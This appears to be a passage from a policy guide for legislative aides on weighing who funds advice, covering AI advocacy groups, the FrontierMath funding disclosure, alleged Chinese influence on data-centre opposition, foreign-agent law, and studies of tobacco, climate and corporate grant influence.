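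One target of such criticism is the Tarbell Center, which publishes Transformer and pays the salaries of journalists who cover AI in other organisations' newsrooms. The centre's director, Cillian Crosson, answered in an earlier Washington Examiner article, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, that it "maintains strict editorial independence from all funders and donors". He added that the fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy. In Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, the centre similarly described a firewall between its funding and its fellows' work. NBC, which hosted a fellow, told its readers that the centre is partly funded by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI risks.

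A firewall can stop a donor from editing an article, but donors can still choose to fund an organisation because they like the subjects it covers, so a firewall addresses only part of the criticism.

The claim that these groups serve Anthropic is also hard to reconcile with recent public criticism of the company. On 18 November 2026, ahead of Anthropic's first public sale of shares, the Center for AI Safety signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories accuse the company of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation" and call on people to reject its attempt to amass power. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, also signed. The centre titled its own announcement *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). According to *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article in The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the movement, the centre has received more than $12 million from Coefficient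 Giving.

The timing of the centre's attack on Anthropic suggests that Moskovitz's money had not bought loyalty to the company. One episode involving one group does not clear every organisation that Moskovitz or Tallinn has funded. But it does suggest that such donors often fund advocacy because of a belief about the dangers of AI, and that this advocacy can harm a company in which they invested. Some critics of Anthropic also have stakes of their own. The statement's signatories include a co-founder of xAI, a competitor.

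A chain of ties between an advocacy group and an AI company can become too long to mean much. The Dossier reported that two employees of the Center for AI Safety incorporated Humans First, a campaign aimed at conservatives, without advertising their jobs. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that some Trump allies wondered whether it was "astroturf", or a fake grassroots campaign. A conservative asked to support the campaign would have good reason to want to know about those jobs. But connecting the campaign to Anthropic takes several more steps, from the centre's grants to a foundation and then to its founder's early investment in the company. At each step, someone else could decide what the group does. The aide should also check whether an early investor still holds the shares.

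### Whether an open funder is less of a problem

Brockman's experience gives some support to the view that a funder with a stake does little harm once the funder's name is public. His gift to Leading the Future was on the public record, and OpenAI's employees objected to it. The super PAC had said that he and his wife would give $50 million. In June he told staff that they had given $25 million and had no plans to give more, and that he felt terrible that the group had become "so much of a distraction" for them. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes the reversal to pressure from staff. An unnamed donor to either network's nonprofit would have faced no such pressure.

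The FrontierMath case shows what can go wrong when a funder is disclosed late. Epoch AI, a research group, commissioned mathematicians to write hundreds of very hard problems for testing AI models, and announced the benchmark, FrontierMath, in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI reported that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems; earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch AI first acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper around that time. In January 2025, after complaints online, Epoch AI admitted that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier, that many of the mathematicians had not known about it, and that it should have pressed for the right to tell them.

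Disclosing OpenAI's name alone would not have told readers enough, because the company also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on them. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement or that the score was false. But readers in December did not know about the relationship, so they could not ask whether OpenAI had access to the answers. Mathematicians who might have refused to work for OpenAI had also lost the chance to refuse.

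Larry Ellison has been publicly known for years as a funder of the Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments around the world. He co-founded Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing to governments and AI developers. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports calculated in 2025 that his foundation had given the institute $130 million between 2021 and 2023 and had since pledged another $218 million. In February 2025, Ellison told Blair on stage in Dubai that governments should combine their data so that AI could use it. That month, the institute published a paper in favour of a national data library for Britain, the kind of policy Oracle could profit from.

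Disclosure made the overlap visible, but the institute remained just as dependent on Ellison's money, and disclosure cannot show what it would have recommended without him. Blair's record is better evidence on that point. His government passed a law for national identity cards in 2006, long before these gifts, so his enthusiasm for large government databases did not begin with Ellison. The money may still have determined how many people the institute could employ to promote the idea and how many governments heard it.

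A funder is worse hidden than disclosed, because people can't object to a hidden funder, ask about its terms or compare the advice with its interests. But a disclosed funder can easily be worse than a different, hidden one. A named company that pays for most of a group's work may influence it far more than an unnamed donor who supplies 2% of its budget. When the funder is known, the aide should also ask what share of the budget it provides, whether it saw the brief before publication, and whether it has any right to approve, delay or own the work.

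## Judging claims of funding by a rival state

An accusation that a hostile government funds a group can damage the group more than a tie to any company, and an aide may hear it long before anyone proves it. In 2026, Americans who oppose new data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, faced this accusation. According to NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*, Jason Smith, who chairs the House Ways and Means Committee, said he had "tracked down Chinese money" in nonprofits that organise the protests.

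The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) makes the fullest case for the accusation. The institute, a nonprofit that mainly promotes the cryptocurrency industry, pointed to Chinese and Russian state media, US nonprofits with a wealthy backer in Shanghai, and European billionaires. In June, OpenAI also reported finding fake social media accounts. The state media outlets publish their propaganda under their own names, so there is no hidden funder to find. The other three kinds of evidence involve different people and money, so an aide should examine each separately.

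### Covert social media accounts

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. Both probably originated in China. The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and hid their location.

OpenAI named one cluster "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators posed as Americans and asked for short comments and comic strips about data centres raising household electricity bills. Fake accounts on X posted them next to links to real news stories. The operators also tried to harass Chinese dissidents and drafted work reports on how to build believable Facebook personas and keep backup accounts. OpenAI thought they probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients.

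The other cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", produced cartoons attacking US tariffs and technology policy, with instructions to show President Trump and leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. Little of it concerned data centres. Linked accounts on X falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. The prompts resembled the work of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not tell which institution the operators belonged to.

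Neither campaign spread widely. OpenAI put "Tech and Tariffs" in the lowest category of a six-step scale of reach because the campaign stayed on one platform and most of its posts drew little or no response. OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" for the data centre posts.

According to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), X announced in August that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which 200, or about one in a thousand, had posted about AI and energy. The discovery may not be new, since TechSpot (2026) noticed that at least two of X's sample images had already appeared in OpenAI's June findings.

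If OpenAI is right about the contracts with provincial governments, they are the best evidence in the affair of a link to the Chinese state. They do not show whether a client asked for posts about data centres or the contractor chose the subject. A contract or message naming the subject would settle this. Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, doubted that a serious government operation would use OpenAI's own product. This objection is fairly weak because OpenAI had earlier caught a person linked to Chinese law enforcement doing much the same.

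None of these accounts gave money to an American group or wrote to a legislature. Because of them, an aide has reason not to treat a large number of anonymous posts as constituents' opinion, but they don't cast doubt on a brief from a named organisation.

### The nonprofits that Singham funds

Neville Roy Singham, an American, founded the software consultancy Thoughtworks and sold it in 2017 for $785 million. *Husband of Code Pink founder being investigated under federal foreign agent* (Lynch and Jacobs, 2026) reported that he moved his business operations to Shanghai at around the same time. According to one count cited by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, he put about $278 million into six US nonprofits between 2017 and 2023.

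Much of the money passed through intermediaries. One group received more than $20 million through shell companies and donor-advised funds, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *Chairman Smith Reasserts Demands for CCP-Linked Non-Profits to Comply with Committee Oversight* (2026). *Did Tax-Deductible Charitable Dollars in the Singham Network Become Political Spending?*, published on the commentator's site White Collar Fraud, calculated that another charity had received $68.8 million from a single donor-advised fund.

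Singham's closeness to the Chinese Communist Party is also documented. *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026) summarises a 2023 *New York Times* investigation, which found that Singham shared a Shanghai office with a Chinese media firm and attended a party workshop on promoting the party abroad. Groups in his network share staff and republish each other's articles. Sen. Cotton's office estimates that CodePink, an anti-war group Singham's wife co-founded, has received about a quarter of its funding from sources linked to him. In January 2026, CodePink published an article against two of Meta's data centres that framed the campaign as opposition to a "new Cold War on China".

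The network plays a smaller part in local campaigns than this might suggest. In a second paper, the Bitcoin Policy Institute listed 21 campaigns across 14 states that the Party for Socialism and Liberation had taken part in. The party shares leaders with nonprofits that Singham funds, but the paper did not show that he funds the party itself. Masley reviewed the cases and found one that the party had clearly led, in Prince George's County, Maryland. The party trained residents there to canvass and gathered 20,000 signatures, and the county executive paused permits for data centres. In DeForest, Wisconsin, a group of ordinary residents led the campaign and the party helped.

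The most important allegation is that Singham's money comes from the Chinese government. Senator Tom Cotton wrote that "various investigations" had found the Chinese government to be the network's "ultimate paymaster". The phrase "ultimate paymaster" comes from a 2024 Delhi police chargesheet against an Indian news site that Singham had funded. A chargesheet is a police accusation for a court to test, but the Bitcoin Policy Institute described the finding as judicial. Singham also had an obvious source for $278 million, since he had just sold a company for far more, even if he did not own all of it.

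Evidence for the allegation would include a transfer from a state body to Singham, or messages in which a Chinese official asked for a campaign or approved a text. The institute offered weaker evidence, such as two sister outlets publishing attacks on US technology policy on the same day. That may show that the outlets coordinate with each other, which few people dispute.

### European philanthropists

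The largest sums cited in the accusation are the least connected to China. The American Energy Institute counted more than $39 million from foreign donors to 12 US groups that oppose data centres. The Bitcoin Policy Institute cited more than $2 billion from six foreign-linked funders to hundreds of recipients. The main donors include the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss, who has lived in Wyoming for decades, and the Oak Foundation in Geneva.

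These grants exist, and many appear in tax returns or on the foundations' own lists. But the totals cover everything the funders gave, mostly over about ten years, to causes such as climate, conservation and health. Masley points out that for much of that time there was no data centre boom to oppose.

The Bitcoin Policy Institute described one funding chain as its cleanest. In 2024 the Wyss Foundation gave $1,255,000 to the educational arm of Americans for Financial Reform, a group concerned with financial regulation. In December 2025 the group and more than 230 others signed a letter asking Congress to halt new data centres. Even this chain establishes only that a signatory had a foreign funder, not that the funder paid for, asked for or knew about the signature.

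The supposed tie to Beijing is a set of Oak grants, including one for $1 million in 2018, meant to make China's overseas construction programme, the Belt and Road Initiative, less polluting. With the 2018 grant, the foundation was trying to change what China did, and nothing suggests that China was funding the foundation. Showing state direction would require evidence that a government instructed or financed the foundation, and that a grant agreement mentioned data centres.

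A legislator may still want to know that a foreign billionaire is a large funder of a group seeking a national moratorium. One of the two organizations Wyss gives through, the Berger Action Fund, is a 501(c)(4) and generally does not have to name its own contributors. The aide can record this as a fair complaint about disclosure without mentioning China.

### What members of Congress asked for

Requests to investigate came from several committees, and they drew heavily on the same few papers.

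| Date in 2026 | Who asked | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Smith and John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China | The Treasury and the IRS to examine tax-exempt groups with ties to the Chinese Communist Party |
| 4 June | Brett Guthrie, chairman of House Energy and Commerce | A briefing from the FBI and White House advisers on foreign campaigns against AI infrastructure |
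| 10 June | Cotton | A full Justice Department investigation of foreign influence on the data centre debate |
| 23 September | Smith and Moolenaar | The IRS to investigate whether groups had broken the terms of their tax exemption by spreading disinformation about data centres |

The April request, in the House Ways and Means Committee's *Chairmen Smith, Moolenaar Call on IRS to Examine CCP-Linked Organizations* (2026), concerned Chinese influence in general. Portuondo's *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* (2026) reports that by June Guthrie's committee was claiming "strong evidence" of foreign involvement in local opposition to data centres. The September letter cited OpenAI and the Bitcoin Policy Institute, according to *Congressional Investigations* (2026), a tracker from the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL).

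In July, Smith's committee also subpoenaed three Singham-linked groups (the People's Forum, BreakThrough News and Tricontinental) for records of foreign contributions and communications with Singham. In October it wrote again and appeared to threaten to question their staff under oath.

A criminal investigation of Singham by a federal grand jury in New York comes closest to an answer. Crozier (2026) reported it on 29 June, citing an unnamed source, in *China-based Marxist funding activism now under DOJ investigation*. Schaper reported that the Justice Department had confirmed it, in *American Socialists’ Billionaire Sugar Daddy Is Under DOJ Investigation*. According to Lynch and Jacobs, the investigation began with foreign-agent law and widened to whether Singham had unlawfully moved money through nonprofits and lied on their tax forms. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it concerns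 data centres. By early December 2026, no charges had come to light, nor had any public reply from the FBI or the IRS to the data centre letters.

Some Democrats fear that the administration will use the IRS against groups it dislikes. They complained in a letter from Rep. Doggett's office (2026) that the agency had left sixteen questions on the subject unanswered for more than four months.

### The sceptics and the accusers

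Masley argues mainly that American opposition to data centres is too large, and began too early, for the foreign activity to explain it. Gallup found in March 2026 that 71% of Americans would oppose a data centre in their area. Local opponents had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects before most of the Singham network's material on data centres appeared in mid-2025. Masley calls the opposition a panic, so he had little reason to defend it against this charge.

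Public hostility to data centers has clear causes. Fortune (2025) reported anger in Republican areas over electricity bills and over noise that had children sleeping in basements with headphones on. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, attributes the hostility mostly to dislike of AI, technology companies, big money and new building.

Researchers who track foreign campaigns have found little evidence of foreign involvement. Dina Sadek of the analytics firm Graphika said in WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* that "domestic US actors are leading the online anti-data center conversation". Her firm found some Facebook pages that produce AI-generated images against data centres. These pages often have administrators in Bangladesh and may exist only to earn money. Masley considers the most serious evidence to be that of another firm,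 Alethea, which found Russian networks planting false stories about data centres in Armenia. Most of the Chinese material Alethea found was open state media.

The search for foreign influence campaigns has probably become less thorough, though. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* argues that political attacks on researchers have damaged the collective ability to understand foreign influence. When fewer people are looking, failing to find a campaign is weaker evidence that none exists. A campaign too small to move national polls could still matter in one county, as the Maryland case suggests.

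Many of the accusers have their own interest in data centres. OpenAI needs them to train and run its models, and "Tech and Tariffs" had attacked the company. OpenAI's report that the posts flopped is therefore more persuasive than its warnings about their significance, because a large foreign campaign would have suited its argument better. Elon Musk, who owns X, also has AI businesses that depend on data centres. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's paper discloses that Sam Lyman, who wrote it, used to be policy director at Riot Platforms, a digital assets and AI infrastructure company.

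In WIRED's *China Didn’t Make Americans Hate Data Centers* (2026), Lyman said he had begun his research after Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on AI risk with two Chinese scholars, which he called "such an obvious psyop". That reading is hard to reconcile with the bill Sanders had introduced a month earlier, which would halt new US data centres but also ban exports of advanced computing hardware to countries without equivalent safeguards, including China.

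Someone who repeats such a claim without records can be sued for defamation. The investor Kevin O'Leary, who wants to build a huge data centre in Utah, named local opponents on television and said they were working with China. In late June he said he had "no evidence" that any of them had Chinese funding. Fox News broadcast a correction, and most of the people he had named sued him.

### When a foreign agent must register

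The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which Congress passed in 1938 to counter Nazi propaganda, allows people to speak for foreign interests as long as they register. An **agent** is someone who acts at the order or request of a **foreign principal**, or under its direction or control, and who does certain kinds of work in the United States, such as trying to influence officials or the public on policy. Agents must register with the Justice Department within ten days of becoming agents, report their income and spending every six months, and label the material they distribute.

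A foreign principal can be a foreign government, political party, company or foundation, or a person living abroad. The definition excludes US citizens only if they live in the United States, so Singham could himself count as a foreign principal. If prosecutors showed that he had directed a group's political work, they might not need to prove that Beijing was backing him. The group could still claim the exemption for work that does not mainly serve a foreign interest.

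Other exemptions cover diplomats, ordinary commerce, lawyers in court, and academic, scientific or religious work that stays out of politics. Someone who lobbies for a foreign company can usually register under the domestic lobbying law instead, which requires less disclosure. This option is not available if a foreign government or political party is the main beneficiary.

Grassley (2025) used FARA disclosures to put China's declared spending on influencing American politics since 2016 at $418 million or more, the most of any country. Concealed work is harder to deal with. In February 2025 the attorney general, Pam Bondi, told prosecutors to bring criminal FARA charges only over conduct similar to traditional espionage, and told the FARA unit to concentrate on civil enforcement and guidance. She also disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence. The Singham investigation shows that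 the department will still open a criminal case under the Act, but the investigation has turned to tax, where prosecutors can prove a false return without proving who directed the work.

Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, which began on 1 July 2025, defines "foreign" more narrowly. Its ordinary tier applies when a **foreign power**, meaning a state, its agencies or its ruling party, directs someone to do political influence work in Britain. That includes lobbying ministers, members of Parliament and senior officials, and public campaigning that hides the foreign power's role. The person must register within 28 days. A stricter tier covers nearly all activity directed by certain named states, which included Russia and Iran but not China when the scheme began.

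Both laws depend on whether the funder directs the recipient, so a grant may fall outside them. Suppose a Danish foundation gives an American climate group $500,000 for general support, and a year later the group decides to oppose a data centre. The group is not the foundation's agent under FARA, because the foundation asked for nothing. If the foundation had asked it to lobby a particular county against a particular project, the group might have had to register. A British group that received the same request would not have had to, because a private foundation isn't a foreign power.

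This leaves a gap, because a donor that funds a group that already agrees with it never needs to give an order. Laws that apply on the basis of foreign money alone, as Hungary's did, close the gap but also cover many groups that nobody directs.

### Open funding from friendly governments

Foreign governments that aren't considered hostile openly fund a good deal of policy research in Washington. In *Big Ideas and Big Money* (2025), Ben Freeman and Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, itself a think tank, counted more than $110 million that foreign governments and state-owned bodies gave to 50 leading US think tanks over five years. The United Arab Emirates gave the most, $16.7 million, followed by Britain with $15.5 million and Qatar with $9.1 million.

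Some of these donors have a direct interest in AI policy. US export controls determine how many advanced chips the UAE can buy for the data centres it is building. The Atlantic Council and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) both publish work on AI and technology exports, and both have listed the UAE as a donor. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, has funded CSIS and the Center for a New American Security, which writes often about chip controls. Such donor lists usually give a range for the size of each gift and seldom link the gift to a publication.

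A government that funds a think tank may ask for specific work in return. Leaked emails that *The Intercept* published in 2017 showed the UAE's embassy paying the Center for a New American Security $250,000 for a study of US rules on exporting military drones, which the UAE wanted to buy. In 2014 the *New York Times* described an agreement under which Norway, a close US ally, paid the Center for Global Development to press American officials to spend more on foreign aid. In both cases, the evidence that a government commissioned policy work is clearer than anything yet public about data centres and China.

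The aide should therefore ask the same questions of a think tank funded by an allied government and a protest group with a backer in Shanghai. House rules require some witnesses to disclose foreign government funding, but they don't require this for a brief sent by email.

### Four questions for the aide

When someone claims that a foreign state is behind a brief, the aide can ask whether the state provided money, whether it directed the work, whether either was hidden, and whether the argument holds up regardless. The table applies these questions to three cases from the data centre dispute and one invented brief.

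| Case | Is there money? | Is there direction? | Is it hidden? | Would the argument stand without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Data Center Bandwagon" posts | Probably, from provincial governments to a contractor | Likely in general, unproven for this subject | Yes, the authors posed as Americans | The effect on bills can be checked against electricity auction results |
| CodePink's article on Meta's data centres | About a quarter of the group's funds are linked to Singham | No public instruction from him or from Beijing | Partly, since reporters traced money that had passed through conduits | The local complaints might, but the "Cold War" framing is a matter of opinion |
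| Americans for Financial Reform's signature on the moratorium letter | Yes, from Wyss to its educational arm | None known | No, the foundation lists the grant | Yes, if the letter's evidence on energy and water is sound |
| A think tank's brief for looser chip exports to the UAE, which funds it | Yes | Unknown until the aide asks who proposed the topic and who saw drafts | The grant is public but its terms are not | Analysts without Gulf money can assess the security risk |

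The accuser should produce the records. If a lobbyist for a data centre developer tells the aide that China pays for a residents' group, the aide should ask for the bank transfer, the contract or the message. A diagram of people who sit on each other's boards is not a substitute. If nothing arrives, the note on file can read "The developer's lobbyist alleged Chinese funding on 3 March but supplied no record."

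If the records show that a foreign state secretly directed the group, the aide should stop treating its brief as evidence of what residents think, and should pass the records to the committee's lawyers. The brief's estimate of next year's electricity bills would still need checking, because residents will pay those bills whoever wrote the brief.

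## How far funding has changed advice on tobacco, climate and technology

Tracing funders is worthwhile only if they affect the advice that lawmakers receive. Researchers can't see what the same advisers would have written without the money, so they have compared funded advisers with unfunded ones, followed the same advisers over several years, or read companies' private papers.

Funded and unfunded advisers can disagree either because funders choose groups that already share their views, which is called selection, or because the money changes a group's views. Suppose five think tanks favour outside audits of AI models and five oppose them. If a company that dislikes audits funds the five opponents, every funded group will oppose audits and every unfunded one will support them, although none has changed its mind. If the company instead funds one of the supporters, and that group then comes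 out against audits, the money has changed its view.

An aide has reason to care whether funders select authors who already agree with them or change authors' views. With selection, each brief still says what its authors believe, but one side can afford more briefs, more staff and more visits to the capitol. When money changes a view, the brief no longer shows what its authors would have concluded without the funding.

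### Tobacco

The largest measured gap between industry-linked authors and others comes from research on passive smoking. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) covers 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Among reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the rest. The gap remained after Barnes and Bero controlled for each article's quality, topic, year and peer review. Three quarters of the reviews did not disclose who had funded them.

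The BMJ news item *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that reviews by authors with industry ties were "88 times more likely" to find no harm. That number is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. Reviews by other authors had a 13% chance of finding no harm, which cannot become 88 times larger. Reviews by authors with industry ties were about seven times as likely to reach that conclusion.

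The comparison can't show whether tobacco companies hired people who already had doubts or persuaded the people they hired, but in at least one case they persuaded a consultant to change his conclusion. According to *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review*, Philip Morris commissioned consultants to write review articles for medical journals. One of them first concluded that secondhand smoke was an independent risk factor for sudden infant death. Company executives encouraged him to change that conclusion, and his published review called the role of secondhand smoke "less well established". The review disclosed the industry's funding but not how far Philip Morris had shaped the text. By 2004, other medical papers had cited it at least 19 times.

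Outsiders know about the tobacco companies' methods mainly because of lawsuits. Settlements with 46 state attorneys general put more than 40 million pages of internal documents online. *The Creation of Industry Front Groups* (Apollonio and Bero, 2007) used about 200 of them to reconstruct the history of a coalition called Get Government Off Our Back.

In 1994 two federal agencies proposed to regulate tobacco as a drug and to restrict smoking at work. That October a public relations firm working for the cigarette maker RJ Reynolds proposed a coalition against regulation in general. Its first membership list was mostly North Carolina tobacco growers and distributors. By 1995 they were no longer listed, and the coalition instead listed 39 national organisations with no obvious connection to tobacco, including the US Chamber of Commerce. Apollonio and Bero found that at least 18 of the 39 had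 received tobacco money and that three more had grown out of groups that had received it.

The coalition described itself as a grassroots movement and held rallies in 12 states in March 1995. RJ Reynolds recruited a Florida state senator to speak at one of them, in a conversation that included "no mention of tobacco". The US House of Representatives passed a freeze on new federal regulations whose text nearly matched the coalition's own resolution. Apollonio and Bero found no evidence showing whether the match was deliberate.

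Many of the member groups already disliked regulation, so RJ Reynolds probably did not need to change their opinions. It benefited because legislators heard those opinions without knowing that a cigarette company had organised the campaign. The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition also signed up groups that did not know who was behind it. But OpenAI had publicly backed the measure that the coalition was formed to promote, whereas Apollonio and Bero found no press coverage from the time that mentioned RJ Reynolds' role.

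When Massachusetts proposed making cigarette companies disclose their products' ingredients, Philip Morris polled the public to learn which other industries it could most effectively bring into the dispute as allies, according to *Hiding in the Shadows*. The company wanted the opposition to look broad and local.

No AI company has had to release internal documents on the scale of the tobacco archive. Tobacco's reputation may therefore differ from that of other industries partly because researchers have been able to read more of its records.

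### Climate and energy

Studies of climate advocacy rely more on tax returns and published texts, and they mostly compare groups with one another. In *Institutionalizing Delay*, Brulle (2014) examined 91 US organisations that opposed action on climate change. They took in just over $900 million a year between 2003 and 2010, of which he could trace about $64 million a year to foundations. The larger figure covers all of the organisations' work, which for many included subjects such as tax and trade, so it is easy to misuse as a measure of spending on climate advocacy.

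Brulle also found that the money was becoming harder to trace. Grants from ExxonMobil's foundation and from foundations linked to the Koch family, who own a large oil and chemicals business, shrank after 2007. Over the same period, two sponsors of donor-advised funds, Donors Trust and Donors Capital Fund, came to supply about a quarter of the foundation money he could trace. The timing is consistent with donors switching to these funds to hide their giving, but it is impossible to tell from the records whether the same donors were involved.

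In *Corporate Funding and Ideological Polarization about Climate Change*, Farrell (2016) used computer analysis to compare 40,785 texts that 164 organisations in the movement against climate action had produced over two decades. Organisations funded by ExxonMobil or the Koch foundations wrote about different themes from the others and were more likely to publish texts that cast doubt on climate science or policy. Because all 164 belonged to the same movement, this difference is not simply one between opponents and supporters of climate action. However, the two funders may have chosen groups whose themes they liked.

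Almond, Du and Papp (2022) scored the tone of about 1,700 reports from 26 university energy centres. Centres that depended on fossil fuel companies for funding wrote more favourably about natural gas than about renewable energy, while less dependent centres favoured solar and hydro power. Gas companies may prefer to fund centres that were set up to study gas, so the funding may not have caused the difference.

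A leaked document from the oil company Mobil shows how one funder thought it benefited from its grants. Mobil's foundation justified each grant in its 1994 budget, usually with a paragraph headed "Benefits to Mobil". *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) reprints several of these justifications. For one grant, the foundation chose a research station in Bermuda where a scientist's findings were already "generally quite supportive of oil industry activities". Another grant went to the National Safety Council, which had a Mobil employee on its board. The foundation's staff noted that "we were successful in 1989" in getting the board to oppose any mandate for alternative fuels until studies had shown that those fuels were safer. The grants were small, from $10,000 to $35,000 each.

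Electric utilities provide some of the clearest examples of groups that seem to have changed position or spoken to order. Bertrand and colleagues retell several that reporters and campaigners uncovered:

- The Florida conference of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from Florida Power and Light. In 2014 it filed comments copied word for word from the company's lobbying material. State regulators cited the comments when they cut their energy efficiency goals by 90%. The conference's director later said that taking the money had clearly meant supporting the utilities.
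- Members of a Cleveland church marched against a plan by the utility FirstEnergy, and their leader voiced concerns about it. The company's foundation then gave the church $100,000, and in the same year the leader was the first to sign a letter supporting the plan.
- The NAACP's St. Louis branch lost its regular grant from Peabody Coal after it criticised coal to the federal environmental agency.

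These cases come closer to showing the effect of funding than any comparison of funded and unfunded groups. But they came to light because they were scandalous, so they can't be used to estimate how often a grant has such an effect.

### Company grants and comments on federal rules

*Hall of Mirrors* is the best attempt to measure that, and the closest match to the aide's problem. When a US agency proposes a rule, it must generally invite public comments and consider them. It publishes a discussion of the comments with the final rule. A comment is therefore much like a policy brief, except that anyone can read it and see how officials responded.

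Bertrand and colleagues gathered comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016 and matched them to the tax returns of large companies' charitable foundations. The data covered 892 companies that commented and about 11,000 nonprofits that commented and received a grant from one of the foundations. They wanted to know whether a grant made a nonprofit more likely to comment on the same rules as its donor, whether the two comments were then similar, and whether officials gave the company more attention.

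An example from Bertrand and colleagues shows why it is hard to judge how far funding changes advice. In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which works to improve access to credit for poor and minority families. A year later both commented on a rule meant to make lenders keep part of the risk on mortgages they sold. The bank warned that one provision would leave some borrowers unable to get a loan. The institute objected to a different provision, a 20% down-payment requirement, which it said would keep a generation of first-time buyers from owning a home. Both wanted looser terms. The bank wanted to sell more mortgages, but the institute had its own reasons to object, since it helps poor families to borrow. Bertrand and colleagues do not accuse either of deception.

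To separate influence from this kind of natural agreement, the researchers repeated the comparison, holding more factors constant each time. They counted a grant as "recent" if the company made it in the same year as the comment or the year before. On average, a given company and nonprofit had a 0.175% chance of commenting on the same rule in any year.

| What the comparison holds constant | Added chance of commenting on the same rule after a recent grant | Added similarity of the two comments after a recent grant |
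|---|---|---|
| The year | 1.167 percentage points | Not reported |
| How the company and the nonprofit each usually behave | 0.727 points | 4.7% of a standard deviation |
| The particular pair, compared with itself at other times | 0.133 points | 6.1% |
| The pair, and how active each side was that year | 0.080 points | Not reported |
| The agency, the company's industry and the type of nonprofit | Not reported | 3.2% |

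The middle column shows how much selection matters. A drug company's foundation tends to support health charities, and the company and the charities both tend to comment on health rules, whether or not the foundation has recently donated. When each pair is compared only with itself, the gap falls to about a ninth of its original size. The remaining gap is still a 76% increase over the average chance, or 46% in the strictest comparison.

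Removing selection probably also removes some influence. If a company funds the same group every year, there is no unfunded year for comparison, so the method cannot detect the effect of steady dependence. The remaining ninth measures only the effect of grants that start or stop.

Bertrand and colleagues also checked grants made the year after a comment. If the company and the nonprofit were just growing closer over a shared concern, joint commenting should be associated with later grants as well as earlier ones. In the strictest comparison, it was associated only with earlier grants. This makes a gradual convergence of interests an unlikely explanation, and is also evidence against the idea that companies mostly pay afterwards as a reward.

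### Whether grants changed what nonprofits said

The evidence on content is weaker. To compare two comments, the researchers used software to turn each into a set of numbers based on its words, with extra weight for words that few other comments contained, and then calculated how close the two sets were. The right-hand column of the table gives the result in standard deviations, which measure how much similarity usually varies from pair to pair. If similarity follows a bell curve, an increase of 6.1% of a standard deviation would move a typical pair from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

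That figure is also uncertain. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large up to one time in ten. Its 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 13%. The 4.7% figure is more certain, but the comparison behind it does not rule out that companies fund groups that generally write like them.

Similar words can express opposite opinions, so Bertrand and colleagues also scored how negative each comment was. A recent grant made no measurable difference to how closely a nonprofit's score matched its donor's. The researchers conclude that the nonprofits were not using their donors' vocabulary to argue against them. But the result is also no evidence that the nonprofits' tone moved towards their donors'. Neither measure could show whether a group that had opposed a rule came to support it.

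They describe two ways to read this evidence. In the harsher one, which they call "comments for sale", nonprofits change what they say in return for money. In the milder one, a company finds groups that already agree with it about a particular rule and pays for the staff time they need to comment. Comparing each company-nonprofit pair with itself rules out general, lasting agreement as the explanation, but a company could still be seeking new allies for each new rule.

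Bertrand and colleagues doubt that companies can aim their grants so precisely. That may be right for hospitals and community centres, whose views on a financial rule nobody knows in advance. It is less convincing for policy groups, because they publish their opinions and large companies employ people in Washington to track them. The same difference may appear in the study's breakdown by type of nonprofit. Research and policy organisations commented more often than other nonprofits, but grants seemed to have less effect on whether they commented. That finding is marginal at best, though it is the most directly relevant to think tanks.

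In their 2018 working paper, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues wrote that companies appeared to use grants "to induce" nonprofits to make favourable comments. The published article more cautiously calls the evidence circumstantial. That wording fits the results better, because they show fairly convincingly that grants affect who comments and when, but only suggest that grants affect what the comments say.

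Even on the milder reading, the funding can mislead officials. An official who sees a bank and an anti-poverty group make the same point may count it as two independent judgements. If the group would have stayed silent without the bank's money, its decision to comment is weaker evidence of how poor families see the rule than the official thinks.

Companies seem to get more attention from agencies when their grantees also comment. Among companies that commented on the same rule, if a company's recent grantee had also commented, the agency's discussion was more similar to that company's comment, by 16% of a standard deviation. Agencies that normally name commenters mentioned such companies 33% more often. Including agencies that rarely name anyone made the effect on mentions much smaller, and in some versions of the analysis it was no longer statistically significant.

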